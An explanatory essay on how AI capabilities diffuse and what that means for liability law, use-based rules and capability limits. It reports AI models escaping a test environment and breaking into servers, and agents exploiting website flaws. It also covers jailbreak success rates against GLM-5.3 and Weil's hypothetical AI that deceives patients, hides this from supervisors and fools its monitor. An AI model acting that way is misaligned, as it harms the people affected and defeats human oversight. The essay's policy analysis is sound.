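# AI Liability and Use-Based Rules When Capabilities Spread Widely

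## How AI capabilities spread, and two kinds of demand

AI liability law determines who pays when an artificial intelligence system causes harm. Use-based rules govern what people do with such systems, regardless of who built them. For example, they might cover software that reads X-rays or programs that rank job applicants. Some people who want safer AI ask governments for these measures. Others ask for more direct limits on who may build, hold or release the most powerful models.

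Which demand makes more sense depends heavily on how fast AI capabilities spread. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a company produces by running an enormous amount of calculation ("compute") on training data. The first company to reach a new capability pays a great deal for it. Within a year or so, others can usually get the same capability for a small fraction of the price, and some developers give it away. Researchers call this spread diffusion. A law drafted for a handful of companies then has to govern thousands of people, many of them abroad and some anonymous.

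### Why a given capability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the standard account, which it adapts from earlier work on how AI systems learn from less data. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars. This buys compute *b* = f_h(*i*), where f_h stands for how much calculation a dollar of chips delivers. That compute yields performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a stands for the quality of the training algorithms. Performance is therefore *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)), and both functions improve every year.

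Improvements in chips and algorithms have two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys better performance.

Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation a dollar of AI chips could buy doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition about every nine months. Together, these rates would cut costs by a factor of roughly 160 in four years. The actual drop was similar. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

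Language models have followed the same path. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a count showing that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) uses an estimate that the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. On that trend, Kembery reckons, in 2029 it would cost as much as a family car to train a model as good as the best of 2024. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, also fell 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, according to a figure cited in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated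 Efficiency Doublings* (2026).

Many algorithmic improvements may help only developers who already train at great scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports one estimate that efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, with a 2,700-fold gain coming from changes that depend on scale. That leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold for everyone else. This figure is far below the paper's other estimates, but if it is roughly right, a small laboratory training from scratch has gained much less from a decade of research than the headline rates suggest.

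Small laboratories, however, do not have to train from scratch. They can, for example, use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes against the wishes of the stronger model's owner. The new model benefits from expensive training that somebody else paid for, but how much it benefits is disputed. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation match the originals on selected benchmarks (standard tests of ability) but do not match their full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and pointed to the hacking skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

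The other shortcut is to download a model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model, modify it and pass it on, and the only remaining cost is the hardware to run it. This spreads a capability faster than any fall in chip prices. The developer of a closed model, which customers reach only through the company's servers, can watch for abuse, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that publishing the weights permanently gives up these controls, and that users can often remove the refusals the developer trained into the model.

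### How far behind the followers are

Cheaper training does not by itself close the gap between the leaders and everyone else, because the performance effect also helps the leaders. They have also kept spending more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the share of top models' performance explained by scale rose over time from 77% to 88%.

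Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, nevertheless expect the gap to close. They argue that each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before, so even a company that outspends its rivals exponentially will end up with little advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that this argument assumes the measure of performance has a ceiling, which the leader approaches first and the others later. Some abilities do have such a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody has gained much by improving them since. It is much less clear whether scientific research or hacking has one. But the dispute hardly matters for a law meant to keep one particular dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, because the followers eventually reach that ability whether or not the leaders stay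 ahead. The important question for such a law is how long they take.

Capabilities currently take months to spread from closed models to downloadable (open-weight) ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has fluctuated rather than steadily shrunk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 trailed by 130 days in early 2025.

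Three months is probably at the short end. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on a measure of general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public benchmarks because developers can tune a model to the questions, deliberately or not. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi suspected this kind of tuning in an earlier Kimi model and guessed that it trailed the leading closed models by six months, though its test scores suggested less. Raschka's method also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer still.

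In cybersecurity, where the danger is most concrete, estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones cluster around half a year. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry from October 2026, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months before. AISI had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, that summer, partly on a simulated company network whose 32-step break-in would take a human expert about 20 hours. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, likewise matched the model's hacking ability to that of a closed model four months older in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put its cost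 at $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for the closed Claude Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices.

One recent case shows how such a gap can help defenders. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that about five months later GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same sort and was available to everybody. In the paper's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, records that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working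 attacks before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release.

Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time before others catch up (*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*). Five months was enough to repair a lot of software, but it is much less time than most legislatures need to pass a statute.

### Uranium, and two kinds of target

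People who want to limit access to powerful AI often compare it with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed for decades by monitoring uranium and enrichment plants. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner tests the comparison by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb, and the degree of enrichment, fell every year. At first, inspectors could still track large stocks and big facilities. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

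Nuclear controls have avoided this problem because bombs have remained hard to make. A bomb still requires scarce material that inspectors can weigh and a plant that is difficult to hide. Training the most advanced AI similarly requires vast clusters of specialised chips, which governments can count because they are physical objects and only a few firms make the good ones. But the number of chips needed for any given ability keeps falling, and Toner notes that a feat that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming computer only a couple of years later. The thought experiment also leaves out a difference in theft. An owner can notice that enriched uranium is missing, but the theft of a model can be harder to detect because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

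Toner concludes that policy can aim at two different kinds of target. A frontier target is the most advanced systems at a given moment. A government that wants to know how close companies are to building machines that generally outperform people can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters, a group that stays small even as the technology advances. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid or make smallpox in a garage. That ability is expensive to achieve at first, but then becomes permanently cheap. Export controls on chips illustrate the difference, since they may well limit how many organisations can assemble hundreds of thousands of graphics processors but will never stop someone from assembling eight in a basement.

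Bernardi and colleagues reach much the same view for a different reason. They argue that controls tied to an absolute level of capability would over time cover more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually individual citizens, while controls tied to whichever developers are ahead remain more practical. Toner grants that defenders can, to some extent in some cases, use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in biology, where attack may be far easier than defence.

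Toner explicitly limits the argument to deliberate misuse by people. It leaves out the danger that an AI system escapes human control, a form of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. That danger probably appears first at the frontier, which would make it a frontier target, but it may not stay there. If models above some level of ability are hard to control no matter who trains them, the danger will spread as training models to that level becomes cheap, and precautions at the leading company will not protect people from a less careful developer that gets there later.

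### Two kinds of demand

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, a first harm follows, and wider consequences come after. The demands of AI safety campaigners differ mainly in which step of that chain they target.

Capability limits apply early, by restricting who may train, hold or release a powerful model. They include licences for developers, outright bans, and thresholds that trigger duties once a training run uses more than a set amount of compute. These thresholds become less effective as training gets more efficient. The version that Toner criticises, from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, would track advanced chips, secure model weights and require technical safeguards to keep dangerous models from malicious people indefinitely.

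Rules on harm and use apply later, and most of them are existing law applied to AI. Negligence is the usual ground for suing someone. The injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, so a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have long applied strict liability to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Product liability falls between the two. A manufacturer or seller is liable for injuries caused by a defective product, and much of the argument in court is over what counts as a defect. Legal systems differ on whether software is a product.

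Damages mean little if the defendant cannot pay them. Compulsory insurance deals with this by barring anyone without cover from an activity, as most countries do with driving. The insurer then has money at stake, which gives it a reason to assess how risky the customer is.

Other demands apply before anyone is injured. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a business to verify who a customer is before serving them. Banks already do this, and the proposals for AI would extend it to firms that rent out computing power or sell access to models. Sector rules are the requirements that regulators of fields such as medicine, aviation and finance impose on everyone in their field. A hospital has to meet the same standard of treatment whether a doctor, an American model or a downloaded Chinese one suggested the dose.

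The hospital also shows why it matters whom the law holds liable. Suppose the dose is wrong and the patient dies. A court might hold the deployer liable, meaning the organisation that put the model to work, in this case the hospital. The hospital is easy to find, has insurance and chose the model, but it cannot change how the model was trained. The court might instead hold the developer liable. The developer could have trained the model better, but may be a company on another continent or a volunteer who modified somebody else's weights and posted the result under a pseudonym. Deployer liability works better when models spread widely, while developer liability puts pressure on those who can still fix a dangerous flaw for everyone. When a criminal runs the model, the deployer is the culprit, and suing for damages is nearly pointless.

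### Four tests

Diffusion does not hurt all of these demands equally, and some it barely touches. Four questions separate them.

- Is there a party the rule can name? A licensing law names developers and a sector rule names hospitals or banks. A rule against misuse of a downloaded model may have nobody to name until long after the event.
- Can the law reach that party? It may be abroad, anonymous, or judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court would award. Written terms do not help much. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the example of Meta's open-weight models, which allegedly served Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.
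- Does the rule act before harm that cannot be undone? A lawsuit comes afterwards, so it prevents harm only by frightening people in advance. Bernardi and colleagues class penalties for this reason among the measures that work before the harmful act, which is fair as long as the person in question expects to be caught and has something to lose. Someone prepared to release a pathogen may meet neither condition, and a company that would go bankrupt anyway in a large enough disaster has less to fear from the damages than their size suggests.
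- Can it be enacted and kept? A rule has to get past the companies it would cost money, and then survive the next election. President Biden's executive order of 2023 imposed reporting requirements on the developers of advanced models. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

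## The case for regulating uses and strengthening defences

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest case for leaving most models alone and regulating what people do with them. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, which treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, and rejects the idea that superintelligence is approaching. In May 2026 they defended their case in another essay for the Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted that AI was changing jobs slowly, but argued that its dangerous abilities emerge in ways even its developers do not foresee, so governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

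Kapoor and Narayanan do not use "normal" to mean slow. They expect workplaces to reorganise gradually around AI, but they grant that an attacker can use a new model at once, without any such reorganisation. For misuse, they focus on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how far society can shift that balance.

### Why they look at the use

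Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the same request to a model can be harmless or criminal. An attacker trying to trick an employee of a large company into giving up a password might use AI to scan social media, pick a target and write a persuasive email. Marketing departments also ask for persuasive emails. The malice lies in how the attacker combines the steps, which happens only in the attacker's own code. The developer therefore can't train the model to refuse the attacker's requests without blocking marketers too. They would put the main defences where the email arrives, in spam filters, browser warnings, operating systems and staff training. They accept that training a model to refuse still discourages casual attackers.

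The example suits their case better than some others would, since a request for step-by-step help growing a dangerous pathogen reveals a good deal about its purpose. But the distinction matters much less for open-weight models, because users can often remove the refusals.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a similar argument about legal responsibility in April 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Howard wrote in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) that the creator of a model, like the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor, cannot rule out harmful use, and that if the law made these creators liable, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to build general-purpose tools. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, Howard proposed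 regulating applications instead, in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) summed this up as legislating systems, not models. Howard later added that, according to a California legislative committee, the drafters had meant the bill to cover systems, but a mistaken definition had made it cover models.

Howard's objection is strong against a law requiring developers to guarantee that nobody misuses their models, but weaker against negligence law, which requires only reasonable care. A carmaker, for example, must fit working brakes even though it cannot stop a customer from driving into a crowd.

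### Why capability limits would have to keep growing

Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with nuclear weapons. Even with uranium to track, governments have needed an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation to limit the spread of these weapons. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, that its core techniques are common knowledge, and that hostile states can match the best models within months.

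If a government accepts that limits delay the spread of an ability by only a few months, its most urgent job is to prepare for when that time runs out. If it instead wants to keep the ability away from malicious people permanently, it has to widen the limits each time the ability spreads despite them. Controls on chip exports do not stop anyone from downloading a model or using one through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on a company's servers. So the government would have to restrict open weights and API access, then license new releases, and perhaps eventually control the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of such limits to say in advance where they would stop.

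Events since then have partly borne them out. In June 2026, as Lawfare recounts, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and a White House adviser accused the company of distilling it from an Anthropic model. Within hours the Treasury Secretary was talking about sanctions, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026). In August *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) objected that the administration's new voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models. Each gap in the controls led to a demand to close it. But officials lifted the June bans by the end of that month, so a government can reverse such restrictions.

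Kapoor and Narayanan also object that a defence with one barrier fails all at once. If someone leaks the weights, or a technical breakthrough makes training much cheaper, there is no other protection because nobody thought it necessary. Limits would leave fewer models on the market, so many products would share the same model's flaws, much as computer worms in the 2000s could spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. And only researchers inside a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

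This shows that a government should not rely on limits alone. It would be a reason to have no limits only if they crowded out other defences. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises that worry, arguing that gatekeeping may divert money and political attention from repairing vulnerable systems. The worry is plausible, though a government can do both. Bernardi and colleagues want much more spending on defences, but they still consider controls on capabilities crucial, and they say their main concern is that readers will take them to be arguing for fewer.

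### "Extraordinary" interventions and their history

Kapoor and Narayanan object to what they call extraordinary intervention, not to government action in general. Extraordinary intervention has three marks. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harms that officials expect but nobody has yet demonstrated. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal government through emergency declarations or executive orders. An intervention need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. On their scale, voluntary testing before release ranks low and chip export controls are modest. The June ban on Mythos would rank high on all three marks, although the model's hacking ability was hardly speculative by then.

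The marks also apply to much ordinary regulation. Drug regulators, for example, require companies to run trials before selling any medicine, including those that turn out to be harmless. The marks are therefore more useful for judging how much evidence a government should provide than for deciding which rules are acceptable.

Kapoor and Narayanan's first historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that all such software contain a "backdoor" for officials, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption program on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first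 draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that became law punished only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions.

Their third case is software that finds security flaws. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program masses of unusual input until something breaks. These tools have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that in the internet's early years 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government help might have reduced the damage.

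Encryption shows how hard it is to contain software, but it mainly protects the people who use it, so its release is weaker evidence about programs that can attack. The bomb law is a clearer model for a use-based rule because it depends on what the person meant to do. Fuzzers are the closest match to AI hacking tools, but a fuzzer only finds a weakness, and a skilled person then has to work out how to exploit it. GLM-5.3, which appeared after Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, can also do much of the work of exploiting the weakness.

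### Adaptation buffers

If limits on AI only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, people need to use that time to prepare. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It begins when a dangerous ability becomes clearly foreseeable and ends when it becomes widely available, so a government can lengthen it by forecasting better or by delaying wide access, which Toner supports for limited periods. Forecasts can be improved through uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the work of making a biological weapon. By 2025, Toner thought that companies could already foresee models that help novices make known pathogens, and that the buffer for that danger had therefore begun.

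Toner suggests using the time to train the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, build the best models into ordinary security software before attackers get equivalent ones, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, Toner suggests vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Toner offers these ideas as a non-expert's sketch, and is impatient with open-source advocates who stop once they have shown that controls would be oppressive and leaky, objecting that this "doesn't help at all with the underlying problem".

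The buffer could also be too short. Somebody may find a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, without warning. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has tested the idea in practice by giving trusted defenders early access to Mythos. Ee and Kraprayoon, who had proposed something similar a year earlier, support the project in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) but think access is not enough. AI speeds up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Developers have to test each repair because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports in 2024. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* also concludes that faster discovery has not led to faster repair.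 The number of flaws that Glasswing's partners found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer anyone is.

The partners were also mostly large American firms. Hospitals, water utilities and ports often run old systems with few security staff, and security companies have little incentive to build products for them. Ee and Kraprayoon want a government programme like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines. It would decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools that a water utility can run, and send engineers to install them. As a small precedent, ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is investing more than $40 million in automated tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that without such work, a buffer may only postpone the damage. China's "zero Covid" policy kept the virus out for about two years, but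 too few old people took the vaccines, and many died when the policy ended.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to find such measures. They borrow from climate policy, which distinguishes cutting emissions from adapting to a warmer world. They define adaptation to AI as reducing the harm expected from a particular ability while taking its spread as given. They sort the measures by where each one interrupts the path to harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. Defence lowers the chance that the attempt succeeds. Remedy limits the damage after it succeeds.

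A terrorist group might use AI to attack a city's power grid. Hostile states have already cut power in Ukrainian cities without AI, and AI might put such attacks within reach of small groups, which have less fear of retaliation. To avoid an attack, governments could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and get better at spotting intruders in critical networks before they act. To defend against one, grid operators could use AI to find and patch their own weaknesses, and share warnings with one another. If the power goes out anyway, backup generators keep hospitals running, engineers who have practised restarting the grid restore power sooner, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

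None of this requires anyone to know which model the attackers used or who trained it, and the generators would help just as much in a storm. Avoidance is the weakest layer, since terrorists are among the people least deterred by the threat of punishment. Remedy also has limits. A city can restart its grid, but a country cannot recall a spreading pathogen, so the earlier layers matter more in biology. There, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the materials, equipment and practical skill that an attacker still needs after getting advice from a model, including by checking orders for synthetic DNA.

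Some of these measures require a party on whom the law can place a duty. Stout, who argues against bans on open models, would place it on firms that provide access to models, because they see new accounts, payments and patterns of queries long before a regulator does and can detect abuse at the lowest cost. American law can also restrict services more easily than files. Sanctions on a foreign developer do not stop an American from downloading its published model, and an emergency ban would conflict with a legal exemption for informational materials, which courts applied when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Yet services are also hard to police. Stout reports that three Chinese laboratories drew more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Policing services also does not prevent misuse of a model that runs on the attacker's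 own computer.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

People who favour this approach often argue that capability limits fail and that rules on use will therefore succeed. Dhar and Sedoc (2026) make this argument in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, written after Anthropic reported that its AI agents had exploited flaws in government websites. They argue that nobody can get hard guarantees from the technology, so society should set guardrails on its use. But Anthropic's incidents happened in its own evaluations and internal work, with no outside customer whose use a rule could govern. The same was true in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A law could count a developer's own testing as a use, but it would then be regulating developers.

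There is fairly good evidence that limits fail when they aim to keep a particular ability out of circulation permanently. Open models follow with similar abilities within months, and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to have accepted this. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their June call to action as an admission that governments can no longer restrict AI's offensive capabilities to well-meaning users.

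The evidence that the alternative works is much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made resilience a main research area of its own because misuse was growing despite attempts at prevention. That supports the need for resilience but does not show that anyone knows how to build it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), releasing models openly can strengthen defences, but it lowers overall risk only if the defences improve and spread faster than the open models do. Repair has so far been the slow step in cybersecurity.

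Use-based law also has drafting problems. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn against labelling whole fields such as insurance or hiring "high-risk", since an insurer might use AI to reject a claim or merely to read a scanned form. The policy writer Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* that rules on use often end up far broader than their friendly reputation suggests.

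Kapoor and Narayanan also allow that they may be wrong about superintelligence. They think most of their proposals, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help however AI develops. Promoting open models is an exception because it spreads defensive tools but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend it "cautiously" and want governments to be ready to change course.

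They say resilience needs legislation, money, cooperation between agencies and a steady flow of warnings to thousands of local bodies. Their most damaging admission is that the American federal government is not known for doing these things well, which they blame on vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades. Even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, they could point to no concrete federal action by May 2026. A restriction on AI companies needs only the President's signature, which helps explain its appeal. They still prefer the slower route, partly because the country will need a working policy process for whatever technology comes after AI.

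## The case for making AI developers pay for harm

Lawsuits require much less of government than Kapoor and Narayanan's programme does. Courts already exist, injured people bring the cases themselves, and no official has to work out how to make an AI system safe. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, argues that liability should therefore be the main tool of AI governance, with regulation filling the gaps. He published the proposal in January 2024 as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract). Harvard (2026), announcing a lecture by Weil, listed its parts as strict liability, compulsory insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Campaigners have since called for strict liability too. In July 2026 the Future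 of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published a model bill that would impose it on frontier developers.

### What negligence leaves out

When a company sells access to a model, the company and its customer can each judge whether the deal is worth it. But if the customer's AI agent defrauds a stranger, the stranger had no say in the deal, and the model's price does not include the loss. Economists call such a loss an external cost, and their usual remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. A tax does this well for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular exhaust pipe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability suits AI better than a tax. Two models of the same size can carry very different risks, so a tax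 on size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one, whereas a victim can often tell which system did the harm and sue the people behind it.

Under negligence, the victim also has to show what those people did wrong. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a smaller car would have done. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat developers the same way. They would check whether the developer did the standard tests and safety training, but not whether anyone should have released a model that nobody understands well. If a criminal then gets round the safeguards and runs a huge internet scam, the victims will probably lose, even if the developer's engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to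 hold.

Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe, so a developer can follow every accepted precaution and still release something dangerous. Negligence law also gives developers little reason to invent better precautions, since courts will hold them only to the established ones. Weil would instead apply strict liability, as courts do to blasting or keeping a tiger. Developers would then have a reason to adopt any measure that costs less than the harm it prevents, including delaying release.

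American judges could do this without a new statute, because they already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Such an activity must pose a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Weil thinks frontier training easily meets the second condition because it takes so much computing power, so the dispute would be about the risk. But the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the activity gets harder to call uncommon as more developers build models with dangerous abilities. Victims could then lose the benefit of the rule as more people become able to hurt them.

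A legislature can avoid the problem by writing strict liability into a statute. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a narrow version, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user was not careless, and the victims may be unable to name any precaution the developer missed. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could have foreseen it.

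### Harm too large to pay for

Strict liability makes cases easier for victims to win, but the firm may not have enough money to pay the damages. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. If a firm worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most 5% of the harm, and the victims or the public bear the rest.

That limit also distorts the firm's decisions before any harm occurs. A precaution that removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster saves society $1 billion on average but saves the firm only $50 million, so the firm has no financial reason to spend more than $50 million on it. Once the possible harm exceeds $50 billion, making it ten times worse doesn't increase what the firm would pay.

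*Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, in the Michigan Law Review, notes that large corporations facing extensive claims for more ordinary harms have often gone into bankruptcy and left their victims with a small fraction of what they were owed. Insurance raises the limit only a little. Weil told Daniel Filan, in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. With a policy that size, the $50 billion firm could cover 6% of a trillion-dollar disaster.

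American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so $10 billion would cover damages for about 1,000 deaths. A disaster that killed a million people would cost about $10 trillion, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, suggests that most of the expected harm from AI comes from cases like these, where nobody could collect damages.

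### Collecting after the near miss

Weil proposes collecting earlier, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's compensation. When an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would charge the company for the catastrophe it risked.

Weil's standard example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, hides this from its supervisors and fools the weaker AI that monitors it. The patients fall ill and sue. The system was misaligned, but this happened to come to light while the harm was limited. A system with larger ambitions might have behaved well until it could do far more damage, and the company could not have known which kind of system it was releasing.

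The size of the award follows from one condition, that the company should expect to pay as much as it expects to destroy. Suppose that releasing a system carries a chance *q* of an accident that a court can compensate, and a chance *r* of a catastrophe of size *H* that no court can. The expected cost of the catastrophe is *rH*. The company can pay for it only if the accident happens instead, so if the court then adds a sum *P*, the company expects to pay *qP*. Setting *qP* equal to *rH* gives

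*P* = *rH* / *q*

Suppose *q* is 1%, *r* is 1 in 100,000 and *H* is $10 trillion, the cost of the million deaths above. The expected cost of the catastrophe is then $100 million. Only one release in a hundred produces an accident, so the award has to be a hundred times the expected cost, or $10 billion. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured *q* or *r* for a real system.

Weil's own formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024), divides the total among the people who sue. Each plaintiff's punitive award *S* is

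*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

Here *N* is the expected harm that no court can compensate, which is *rH* above. *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. *EP* measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and *EA* is its average over all compensable injuries. The last fraction shifts money towards the accidents that most resemble the catastrophe.

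If only one accident is possible, with cost *C* and probability *q*, then *CT* is *qC* and *CP* is *C*. The last fraction is 1, and the formula gives *rH*/*q*, as in the derivation.

But Weil then writes that estimating *CT* means estimating the harm the system has actually done. That makes *CT* equal to *C* and shrinks the award to *rH*. In the example, the company would pay $100 million instead of $10 billion. Since it pays only one time in a hundred, it would expect to pay $1 million for a $100 million risk.

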